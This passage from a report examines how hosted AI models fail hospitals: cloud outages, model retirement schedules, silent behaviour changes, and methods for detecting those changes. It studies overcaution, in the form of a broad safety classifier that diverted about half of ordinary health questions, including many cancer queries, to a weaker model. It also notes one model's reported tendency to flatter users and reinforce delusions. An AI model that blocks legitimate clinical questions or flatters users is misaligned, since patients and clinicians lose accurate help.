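The outage also affected American hospitals. Tufts Medicine in Boston, which had moved its whole record system to AWS, had slowdowns but insisted that the outage never compromised clinical care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*. Westchester Medical Center in New York lost the call centre and scheduling systems for its physician practices. MedCity News (2026) reports both cases and adds that lab results at Tufts were late. All of these effects concern records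 and administration. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that ChatGPT also went down for some users that night, but no hospital seems to have said publicly that it lost an AI tool.

Nine days later, Microsoft disrupted its own cloud with a mistaken configuration change to Azure Front Door, the service that directs web traffic to Microsoft's products and many customers' sites. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours, while Pingoru's *StatusCast incident* (2025) gives the official window as 8 hours 20 minutes. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) found that Microsoft's servers were refusing connections, which pointed to a configuration fault rather than overload. It was the second such incident with Front Door that month.

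Pingoru's *Nuance Dragon Medical DE incident* (2025) records a disruption of 12 hours 47 minutes to the German service of Dragon Medical, Microsoft's AI speech recognition software for doctors. Users who signed in through the central login got an error page. The Front Door fault began at 4:45 pm German time, but the first notice appeared at 5:58 pm, and the advice to switch to downtime procedures came at 7:41 pm, almost three hours after the fault began.

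The outage was probably shorter than the log indicates, since Microsoft was telling users around midnight that they might be able to regain access. The notice also seems to have been written for every region, so it does not show how many German doctors noticed the outage. Those who did could presumably type instead.

### Outages at the AI companies

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok failed within a few hours of each other. Outages of AI services are common (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*), but three within hours is unusual.

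Monitor's Slovenian report *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) says that Claude had errors from 3:23 to 6:16 pm in central Europe. The end time matches Anthropic's, and the errors affected both the API and the website. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds that some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours, and that OpenAI had a 34-minute routing error followed by more errors.

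SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic blamed only "an infrastructure issue", and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies have identified no common cause. The link is unproven, but a hospital that keeps Grok as a fallback for Claude should at least ask whether both run in the same building.

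OpenAI's errors affected ChatGPT and its coding tool, and the reports do not mention its API. The same was true on 25 November 2026, when ChatGPT had elevated errors for 4 hours 24 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). A doctor using ChatGPT in a browser may lose access while clinic software that uses the API keeps working.

Two days earlier, Anthropic's API did fail. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records errors for 1 hour 18 minutes, and Anthropic's notice listed five current models "and other Claude models". A hospital whose software requested a fixed model snapshot would probably have seen errors that morning too.

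### When the notes do not arrive

The fullest public incident record for a note-taking tool is for Dragon Copilot (formerly DAX Copilot), Microsoft's AI scribe. Pingoru logged 26 incidents for it and related products between April and early November 2026. The log can overstate the disruption, because incidents often stay open long after the users' problem is over. One from 4 August remained open for eight days, though Microsoft had reported a fix within two hours.

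The longest real interruption seems to have been on 28 August, when a power failure hit an American data centre. Doctors could still record consultations, but those using the standalone version could not see the drafts for more than seven hours. Drafts kept reaching doctors whose scribe was built into their record system. Microsoft switched to spare machines, but the problem continued. It had started to switch back when it discovered that its earlier repairs had worked.

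In these incidents, drafts are usually delayed rather than lost. On 13 August summaries got stuck for about three hours, and Microsoft later recovered all of them. The support line had been broken since the previous evening, so clinicians could not get help by phone that day. On 9 October drafts were delayed from 9:28 to 10:30 am Eastern time, and the first public notice went up at 10:16.

None of these notices mentions harm to a patient, though a status page is unlikely to report it. Nearly all the incidents were in American data centres and so affected mainly American hospitals, but they are still evidence of how this kind of product fails.

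### The CrowdStrike failure, for scale

The best-measured technical failure across hospitals was the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, distributed a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each machine by hand.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses scans of the internet addresses of US hospitals that have the Epic record system. The researchers were already running these scans to detect ransomware attacks. Immediately after the CrowdStrike update, they saw disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34.0%). They then looked up 1,098 services that had gone offline and judged that 239 (21.8%) directly concerned patient care, such as imaging, fetal monitoring and access to records.

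The paper reports that 321 services (58.1%) were back within six hours and 43 (7.8%) were out for more than 48 hours. These figures almost certainly count hospitals, not services. The percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals that showed a disruption in the address scans, whereas 321 is only 29% of 1,098.

Tully and colleagues measured internet signals, not patient outcomes. A hospital that appeared offline from outside may have had an internal workaround.

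The repairs also disrupted a clinical AI tool, Microsoft's cloud dictation service. Five days after the update, the American hospital group Providence passed on a warning that the repair work might prevent doctors from logging in or make their words appear late (*Service Disruption Update*, 2024).

### What foreign control adds

Most of these faults would have hurt a hospital in the provider's own country just as much. Foreign control makes a few things worse, but less than one might expect.

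A foreign provider may restore service in its home market first. On 6 November 2026, administrators in several countries could not log in to the console that manages Dragon accounts. Microsoft fixed the problem region by region, starting with the United States, then Canada. Customers in other regions, including Germany and France, waited about 40 minutes longer than those in the United States. Dictation kept working, and the order may have had a technical reason.

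Support hours matter less for the largest providers. The Anthropic failure of 23 November began at 1:50 am in San Francisco, and Anthropic had deployed a fix 18 minutes after its first notice. A small integrator with one office may have its engineers asleep when a clinic eight time zones away opens. A company that schedules risky maintenance for its own quiet hours may also be scheduling it for a foreign clinic's busiest ones.

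Undersea cable failures can disrupt clinical AI when its servers are far away, whoever owns them. In May 2024, damage to two cables off South Africa slowed the internet across much of East Africa, including Kenya. A model running in a local data centre would not depend on those cables, even if an American company owned the data centre.

Legal remedies for outages are weak for all customers. Microsoft's service-level agreement, which promises a level of availability, now covers Dragon Copilot, but customers can claim only a credit on their bill. Microsoft 365's record-low availability did not trigger a payout. If the hypothetical hospital paid four cents per patient, as Penda did, a full refund for 44 hours of downtime would come to about eleven dollars. An American hospital would get no more, though it could sue in its own courts.

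### Compared with a hospital's own servers

The AWS outage lasted about 15 hours and, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025), called into question a core premise of the cloud, that a central team of good engineers keeps servers running better. The premise may still be true, since hospitals' own networks also fail. A week earlier, a network outage forced Heywood Hospital in Massachusetts and its sister hospital in Athol to divert ambulances, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Massachusetts hospitals contend with IT outage* reported. When a successful cyberattack forces a hospital into downtime procedures, those procedures last more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

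This comparison is not fair either, because successful attacks are the hospitals' worst cases, and hospitals do not publish logs of their small failures as cloud companies do. Still, anyone who moves a model in-house to escape 44 hours of downtime a year should be sure that their own system will have less.

One clear disadvantage of the big clouds is that their customers lose service at the same time. Heywood and Athol could send ambulances elsewhere because other hospitals were working. When ten hospital sites switch to paper on the same morning, the next nearest hospital may be on paper too.

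## Planned retirement of model versions

When a provider retires a model version, customers lose access to it permanently, whereas outages usually end within hours. The provider normally publishes the retirement date in advance. Most hosted models are retired within a year or two, so a hospital that relies on hosted models for several years should expect to go through more than one retirement. Providers' published retirement rules contain no exception for health care.

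### From release to shutdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On 11 June 2026 it gave notice that it would shut the model down on 11 December 2026, and its list still showed that date in mid-November. Between notice and shutdown, a model is "deprecated", which means it works as before while customers move to something else. After the shutdown, software that requests GPT-5 by either its dated snapshot name or its alias will get an error, because OpenAI is withdrawing both names on the same day.

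The recommended replacement changed during those six months. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a table that lists GPT-5.5 as the replacement, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A hospital that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 could still use it, since OpenAI has not announced its retirement, but the hospital would be starting on an older model with less time left before retirement.

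Some companies send requests for a retired model to a newer one instead of returning an error. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots and automatically moved customers on its regional service to GPT-5.1. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on that service anywhere before then, so a hospital that kept its processing in Sweden could not have tried the new model there first.

Microsoft's customers can choose whether a model upgrades automatically or stops working on its retirement date. For the sepsis triage tool, stopping is probably safer, since a wrong score can do more harm than a missing one. An automatic upgrade is less disruptive for an AI scribe whose drafts a doctor reads and corrects.

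### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, though previews may get only two weeks. It may also move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would end on 14 January 2027, only three months later, and its list does not include a reason for the short notice. If Penda's clinics still get GPT-4o directly from OpenAI, they have until that date to retune AI Consult for another model.

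According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Each current model has an earliest planned retirement date, normally a year after release. These dates do not apply to Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service or on the version of Google's cloud that Google manages, where Amazon and Google set their own schedules. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API about retirements but tells those on cloud platforms not to rely on an email.

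The same model snapshot can stay available longer from one host than from another. Microsoft's regional service dropped the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. A hospital needs to know which host its integrator uses before it can look up the right retirement date.

Smaller hosts can give much less warning. Databricks gives 30 or 90 days' notice of a retirement, and DigitalOcean gives 14. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones.

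| Company | Notice before retirement | Minimum life | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | None | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | About 12 months | They fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with an email at least 60 days before | Usually 18 months, less for some models | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's settings |
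| AWS | 6 months for most new models, 45 days for others | Varies by model; 12 months for older ones | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks to a month in recent cases | None announced | They go to a newer model |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | None announced | They fail |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | None announced | They fail |

Under AWS's rules, once a model enters its notice period, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A hospital could lose its fallback model this way, because it might go 15 days without using a model it keeps only for emergencies.

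Models on Google's developer API have had the shortest lives. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, 56 days later. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning, although Google also lists retirements on a separate page. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October and called its most capable model, will last 63 days. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google gave notice on 1 December that it would redirect requests for Argon from 15 December.

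Retirement dates on this API also move both earlier and later. Customers using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash were at one point preparing for the models to be retired on 17 June 2026, and one complained on Google's developer forum, in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, that the successors were still previews. Google did not retire the models in June. On 18 September it wrote that they were "not deprecated", and on 2 November it gave notice that it would redirect them on 1 December.

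Google's cloud platform, which large organisations are more likely to use than the developer API, seems to keep models available for longer. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still list Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported in mid-November, more than a month after the developer API stopped serving it.

Heilmeyer, Böhringer and colleagues (2024) tested models for writing eye clinic reports at the University of Freiburg's medical centre in Germany. In *Viability of Open Large Language Models for Clinical Documentation*, they noted that OpenAI described its updates only about two weeks ahead and removed old versions after three months, whereas clinical software needs thorough validation before anyone uses it on patients.

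OpenAI now gives much longer notice. Microsoft has also lengthened the typical life of a model, from a year in its July 2025 policy to 18 months. Anthropic's notice rose from about two months in September 2024 to six in early 2025, but has been about two months in every case since December 2025. Google's two weeks' notice for Argon is as short as the notice that Heilmeyer and colleagues objected to.

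### Research on models that no longer exist

Hospitals choose tools partly on published evidence, which can also outlast the models it describes. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this happens. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 PubMed abstracts. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96.2% accurate. They then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most used models.

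The study found 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions. Open-weight models, which have no retirement date because anyone can keep a copy, made up 12.2%, and the rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot that have no public version history. In 41.6% of all mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out (256 mentions) or had a retirement date within two years of publication.

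The abstract reports a median of 538 days from publication to retirement, while the results section reports a mean of 546 days and no median. Both figures could be correct. The results section also gives the number of abstracts as 65,955 in one place, but its percentages fit only a total of 61,077. These inconsistencies do not change the overall findings.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. The model appears in 172 papers, 57 of which were published after its retirement. GPT-5 appears in 182 papers according to the text and 170 according to a table. Either way, OpenAI's shutdown of GPT-5 in December puts all of them inside the two-year window.

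The 41.6% figure is already too low. GPT-4o, the second most mentioned model with 1,318 mentions, had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their list, so none of its papers counted. OpenAI has since set a date in January 2027, which puts every GPT-4o paper published since mid-January 2025 within two years of the model's retirement. If all GPT-4o papers were published in that period, the share would be 56%. The model snapshot that the team used to extract the model names is also on OpenAI's shutdown list.

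A model named in a paper is not necessarily in use at a hospital, so the study doesn't measure how many clinical tools face retirement. But a hospital that wants to repeat the Kenyan trial of AI Consult on its own patients will soon be unable to get the same model from OpenAI. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that a provider may also alter a model before retiring it, without changing its name.

### A calendar for one hospital

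The longer a hospital takes to deploy a model version, the less time it can use that version before retirement. Heilmeyer and colleagues give no duration for validation, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose the hypothetical hospital picks a snapshot for its sepsis tool on the day of its release. The integrator needs three months to adapt its software and tune the alert thresholds. The hospital then runs the tool for three months without showing nurses the scores, spends two months on approval by its safety and data protection staff, and trains its nurses for one month. The tool goes live nine months after the snapshot's release.

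The three-month test is so long because sepsis is uncommon. If 2% of the 150 daily patients have it, the hospital sees three cases a day, or 270 in 90 days. If the model catches 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 270) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 percentage points either way. Two weeks of testing would produce only 42 cases and a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate might plausibly be anywhere between 74% and 96%.

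The hospital could save time by testing the new model on last year's triage notes. The test requires records of which patients turned out to have sepsis, and it doesn't show how quickly scores arrive on a busy night or what nurses do with them.

| Snapshot | Life from release | Left when the tool goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash on Google's developer API | Under 2 months | None |
| A Claude model retired at Anthropic's earliest date | 12 months | 3 months |
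| GPT-5 on OpenAI's API | 16 months | 7 months |
| A model with Microsoft's usual life | 18 months | 9 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) on OpenAI's API | 29 months | 20 months |

Anthropic's earliest retirement date is a reasonable assumption. The company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the snapshot's name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months.

Replacing a model should take less time than introducing the tool, because the software exists and the nurses know it. This report assumes one month for the integrator's work, two for testing and one for approval. The integrator may have to change settings as well as thresholds, since settings that worked with an older model can cause errors with a newer one. For instance, many developers set a model's "temperature" to zero to make its answers as repeatable as possible, but the latest version of Anthropic's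 API returns an error if a request includes any temperature setting.

Four months is shorter than OpenAI's standard six months' notice, but longer than the three months it gave for GPT-4o or Anthropic's 60 days. Microsoft's customers know a model's retirement date from launch, but they do not know which replacement to test until Microsoft chooses it 90 to 120 days before that date. Microsoft's schedule from June 2026 lists 14 October as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, with no replacement yet.

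A hospital can avoid a rushed replacement by testing a successor before the retirement notice arrives. If a model lasts 12 months, testing would have to start in month eight, a month before the original tool goes live. If the hospital always moved to a newly released model and each lasted 12 months, it would use each replacement for eight months and spend four of those months testing the next. With 18-month models, it would use each replacement for 14 months and still spend four months testing the next.

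Customers can sometimes extend access to a retiring model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS allows customers to make private arrangements with the model's provider. Microsoft does not grant extensions.

### Why providers retire models, and whether the new one is better

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Even an old version with few users takes up hardware. Google gave a similar reason in September when it limited its 2.5 models to existing users. In a 2026 email to developers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI mentioned reliability and a simpler choice of models.

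These reasons mostly concern the provider's convenience, but customers may also benefit. Google Cloud says its latest models tend to perform better than older ones, and AWS says new versions are more accurate and safer. Companies would say this regardless, but it is probably true on average, and some old models have known faults. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. A hospital that kept using GPT-4o would keep that weakness, and a model that tends to agree with its user is a poor choice for checking a clinician's diagnosis.

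A model that is better on average can be worse at a particular task, as Heilmeyer and colleagues pointed out in 2024. This matters for a triage score, because a small shift can move patients across an alert threshold. The suggested successor may also come from a cheaper range. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Flash model, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano. Luna may well beat GPT-4o at sepsis triage, but the hospital has to test it to find out.

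Retiring a model can also change the country where patient notes are processed. The developer of a Canadian family wellness app, not a hospital tool, had to keep its processing in Canada. It wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that the recommended replacements seemed to run only on American, European or global servers. Google Cloud began processing Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada on 9 November 2026, so Canadian customers who are content with that model can keep their processing in the country.

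## Changes to a model while it is in use

A hospital at least knows when a provider will retire a model. Providers and hosts can also change a model's behaviour, deliberately or by mistake, without changing its name. The hospital's software still receives answers in the usual format, so nothing prompts anyone to check them.

Nearly all the evidence of such changes comes from chatbots, coding tools and exam questions. No hospital seems to have published a case of a hosted language model changing during clinical use and harming a patient. This is only weakly reassuring, because a hospital would struggle to notice the change. A nurse who sees one wrong sepsis score cannot tell whether the model has got worse or was always wrong about similar patients.

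### What can change behind the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in a deployed system's behaviour that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. A company can make one without changing the model, because the software around it also affects the system's answers.

A model's weights change when its provider trains it further, and the provider can point an existing alias to the new weights overnight. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

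Hosts can also compress the weights. Companies often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding it to 8 or 4 bits halves or quarters the memory needed, which makes the model cheaper to run but adds a small error to every calculation. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing its format.

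A system prompt is a set of instructions that software adds to every query. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot Grok had three incidents in 2025 after rogue employees or faulty updates changed its system prompt. In a clinical product, the integrator writes most of these instructions, so this kind of change is more likely to come from the integrator.

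Providers and hosts also screen requests with safety classifiers, which they can retrain at any time. By default, Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models behind a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model may answer a question through one host but not the other.

The routing, which decides which machine (and sometimes which model) handles a request, can also change, as can the serving software that runs the weights on the chips. Even a system that is working normally gives slightly different answers to the same query, partly because the number of other requests on the machine affects the rounding. Anyone looking for a real change has to distinguish it from this variation.

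### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, scores nine providers on 29 questions, such as whether the company offers fixed versions, whether its changelog covers changes in behaviour, and whether its safety reports name the exact model they describe. It also scores seven hosts on four extra questions.

The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). The average is not very informative, because it adds together things as different as a machine-readable changelog and published safety measurements. The answers to particular questions matter more to a hospital:

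| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the tested model is the one it serves | 0 |

Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) document changes in how existing models behave. The nine are much better at announcing new models and prices.

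OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for systems called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. API customers request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not identify which snapshot produced the results. Customers therefore cannot match the results to the model they use. Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it tested, but it offers no way to check that the API serves that snapshot. The API returns a model name with each answer, but the provider's own software fills in that name.

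Replicate, a model-hosting company, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A customer who recorded the code during testing can request exactly the same files later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run those files, but this requires less trust than relying on a product name.

One person did all the scoring, though Bucknall then audited the evidence behind it. The scorecard measures only what providers disclose, so a provider with a low score may rarely change its models, but a hospital cannot find out whether it does.

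### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude was giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that Anthropic found in the systems running its models. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfigured group of chips corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models for three days to just over a week. For almost two weeks, a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose tokens.

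*Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on Anthropic's status page, lists the API among the affected services and dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic opened the incident about four weeks after that fault began and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped identify the problems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

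Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand, and nothing in these accounts contradicts that. But requesting a fixed snapshot of Sonnet 4 did not protect customers, because the weights had not changed. In the hypothetical emergency department, which sees about six patients an hour, a fault in 16% of requests would affect about one patient an hour. A nurse might notice stray characters in an answer, but an answer with a slightly worse choice of token would look normal.

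Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but in spring 2026 it again shipped changes whose effects its tests missed, this time in its coding tool and two related products. The API was unaffected. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, which it did tell users about. A caching bug made the model lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. A new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten answers, made the code worse.

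The line about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it ran a broader set, and it removed the line four days after release. An integrator that tells its scribe to write shorter notes is making the same sort of change, probably with far fewer tests.

### GPT-4 in 2023, and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which made this problem widely known, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime number questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

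*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, shows that the study did not justify many readers' conclusion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so the critique argues that a change in guessing habits looked like a collapse in ability. The June model's code was marked as failing largely because the model added text around it, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

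Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from this balanced test. The critics used harder composites, each the product of two primes above 30. More than half of ordinary composites are even, and the March model got about 70% of the study's composites right. So the June model probably did worse at this task, though it is less clear that it had lost any underlying ability.

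If a model can still recognize the signs of sepsis but now needs a different prompt to do so, a hospital's patients are hardly better off than if the model had lost that ability. The critics make a similar point about products built on the API.

GPT-4's decline on medical questions was much smaller. On 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam, its score fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, which is about 15 more wrong answers and could be partly chance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review, cites a separate study in which GPT-4 took a radiology training exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of those answers would have differed even if it had taken the exam twice on the same day.

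These snapshots were named and dated, so strictly speaking the study is about a known version change. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance might get worse on some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Fable 5 and health questions

The best clinical example of a service changing under the same model name involves a safety classifier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8, out of concern that Fable 5 could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic says it made the classifier very broad because building a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

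Ordinary health questions often contain biological words. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, had four days to test the effect before the June suspension. They used the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health questions that people type into search engines. They entered each question once through the Claude website, in a new conversation. Two reviewers independently recorded whether a notice of the switch to the other model appeared before the answer. They agreed on 474 of the 500, and a third reviewer settled the rest.

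Fable 5's filter diverted 243 questions, or 48.6% (95% confidence interval 44.2% to 53.0%). Fable 5 fully answered 236 and began to answer the other 21 before a safety interruption cut it off. Adiniaev and colleagues consider these 21 the more worrying cases, since a partial answer may lack the warning that would have followed.

The filter diverted 32 of 36 questions about cancer, 23 of 29 about pregnancy and reproduction, and 34 of 50 about infectious disease, but only 5 of 19 about mental health. It diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let through the same question about high blood pressure.

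Anthropic had estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a diversion. That figure is not directly comparable with the study's, because it covers sessions of every kind and a session can contain many questions. The study sampled questions in alphabetical order, an odd method because it groups them by their first word, but reweighting the results to match the whole collection gave a diversion rate between 47.5% and 48.8%. A more serious gap is that the study did not record Opus 4.8's responses to the diverted questions. Opus 4.8 may well have answered most of them properly, so the study does not show that users went without help.

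On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. If diversions among the 500 questions fell by the same proportion, about 36 questions would still go to another model, though nobody has published a repeat of the study. Fable 5 still diverts requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

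Anthropic said at launch that the filter was deliberately broad, and it announced the August change with its date, its rough size and the model's name. Even so, the name "Fable 5" covered two very different services. A hospital that tested a tool in July would have measured a mixture of Fable 5 and a weaker model, and from August it would have been using a different mixture. The new mixture was probably better, but the hospital's July test had not measured it.

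The date also depended on the host. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the new classifier reached Anthropic's own services on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds to follow. The page dates from September or later but gives no dates for those clouds. Opus 5 has also replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that takes over biology questions.

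Such a filter could cause more problems for clinical software than for a person using the website. The website shows a notice and switches models automatically, but on the API the integrator has to set up the switch. Until then, a blocked request returns a success code and a note that the model stopped. Software that checks only for error codes would treat this as a normal reply without a score. If the integrator had also programmed "no alert" to appear as a green tick, a patient whose request was blocked would appear to be safe.

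The filter checks all input to the model, including attached records. It diverted 27 of the 30 test questions that contained the word "cancer". People with cancer are at higher risk of sepsis, so a filter like the one in June might have left some of the patients who most needed scores without them. This is speculative, because only 1 of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment triggered the filter, and triage notes are worded differently from search queries.

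Filters also differ between versions of the same product. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not divert biology questions, while its successor, Opus 5.5, has a filter like Fable 5's. A hospital that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore also gets a new filter.

### How a hospital can detect a change

The simplest precaution is for the integrator to request a fixed snapshot and record the model name returned with every answer, so that an alias cannot switch to a different model unnoticed. Someone has to check the provider's documentation to know which names are fixed, because a name's format can be misleading. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's undated names have referred to fixed snapshots, whereas Google's cloud also offers names that always point to its latest stable model. As the Claude faults showed, a fixed snapshot does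 not protect against changes to routing or filters, or against faulty servers.

The hospital therefore also needs a frozen test set of stored cases with known outcomes that it sends to the model repeatedly. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest writing down measurable requirements for the system in advance. For a sepsis tool, these might be that every reply contains a valid score and that the model catches at least 90% of septic patients. The paper also advises sorting the cases by risk and judging each group separately, since a better average can hide a worse result in one group. A hospital might separate out children, patients on chemotherapy and patients with very short notes.

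Chishti and colleagues tried their method on 25 programming prompts with seven Claude models. Results for tasks that required a strict output format changed a lot between versions, while database and login code stayed stable. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change in Anthropic's systems, but they worked by hand through the website, and identical prompts gave different results from run to run, so chance explains the failure at least as well. For this reason, a hospital should send each stored case several times.

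Statistical tests can check the model for changes between replays without using any medical content. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test, which compares a batch of answers from the API with a batch from a trusted reference to determine whether both could plausibly come from the same model. The test needs only the text of the answers, but it uses many queries.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its highest-rated token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied, though, the answer varies between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. To find prompts that produce such ties, they send random short inputs three times each and keep those that get different answers. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Later they request three more answers to each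 and check whether the mix has changed.

Suppose a prompt used to produce either of two words with equal probability. If the model has not changed, the chance that three new answers all match each other is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, so a match on a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. The same reasoning suggests that a small change would first affect patients whose notes lead the model to assign nearly equal probabilities to an alert and no alert.

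Chauvin and colleagues used this method to check 53 model services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host Together AI began on 29 January to send requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 US cents per service per year.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. It checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. In both studies about 15% of the services changed, although one lasted 23 days and the other over four months. The methods and sets of services differ too much to turn this into a yearly rate.

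Neither method suits every model. Many APIs do not return probabilities, and Anthropic's latest API rejects the temperature setting that the cheaper test uses. Chauvin and colleagues mostly monitored inexpensive models, so their results may not hold for the strongest ones. The tests also react to any change, including a harmless software upgrade. A hospital could sensibly run an extra replay of the stored cases when one of these tests detects a change.

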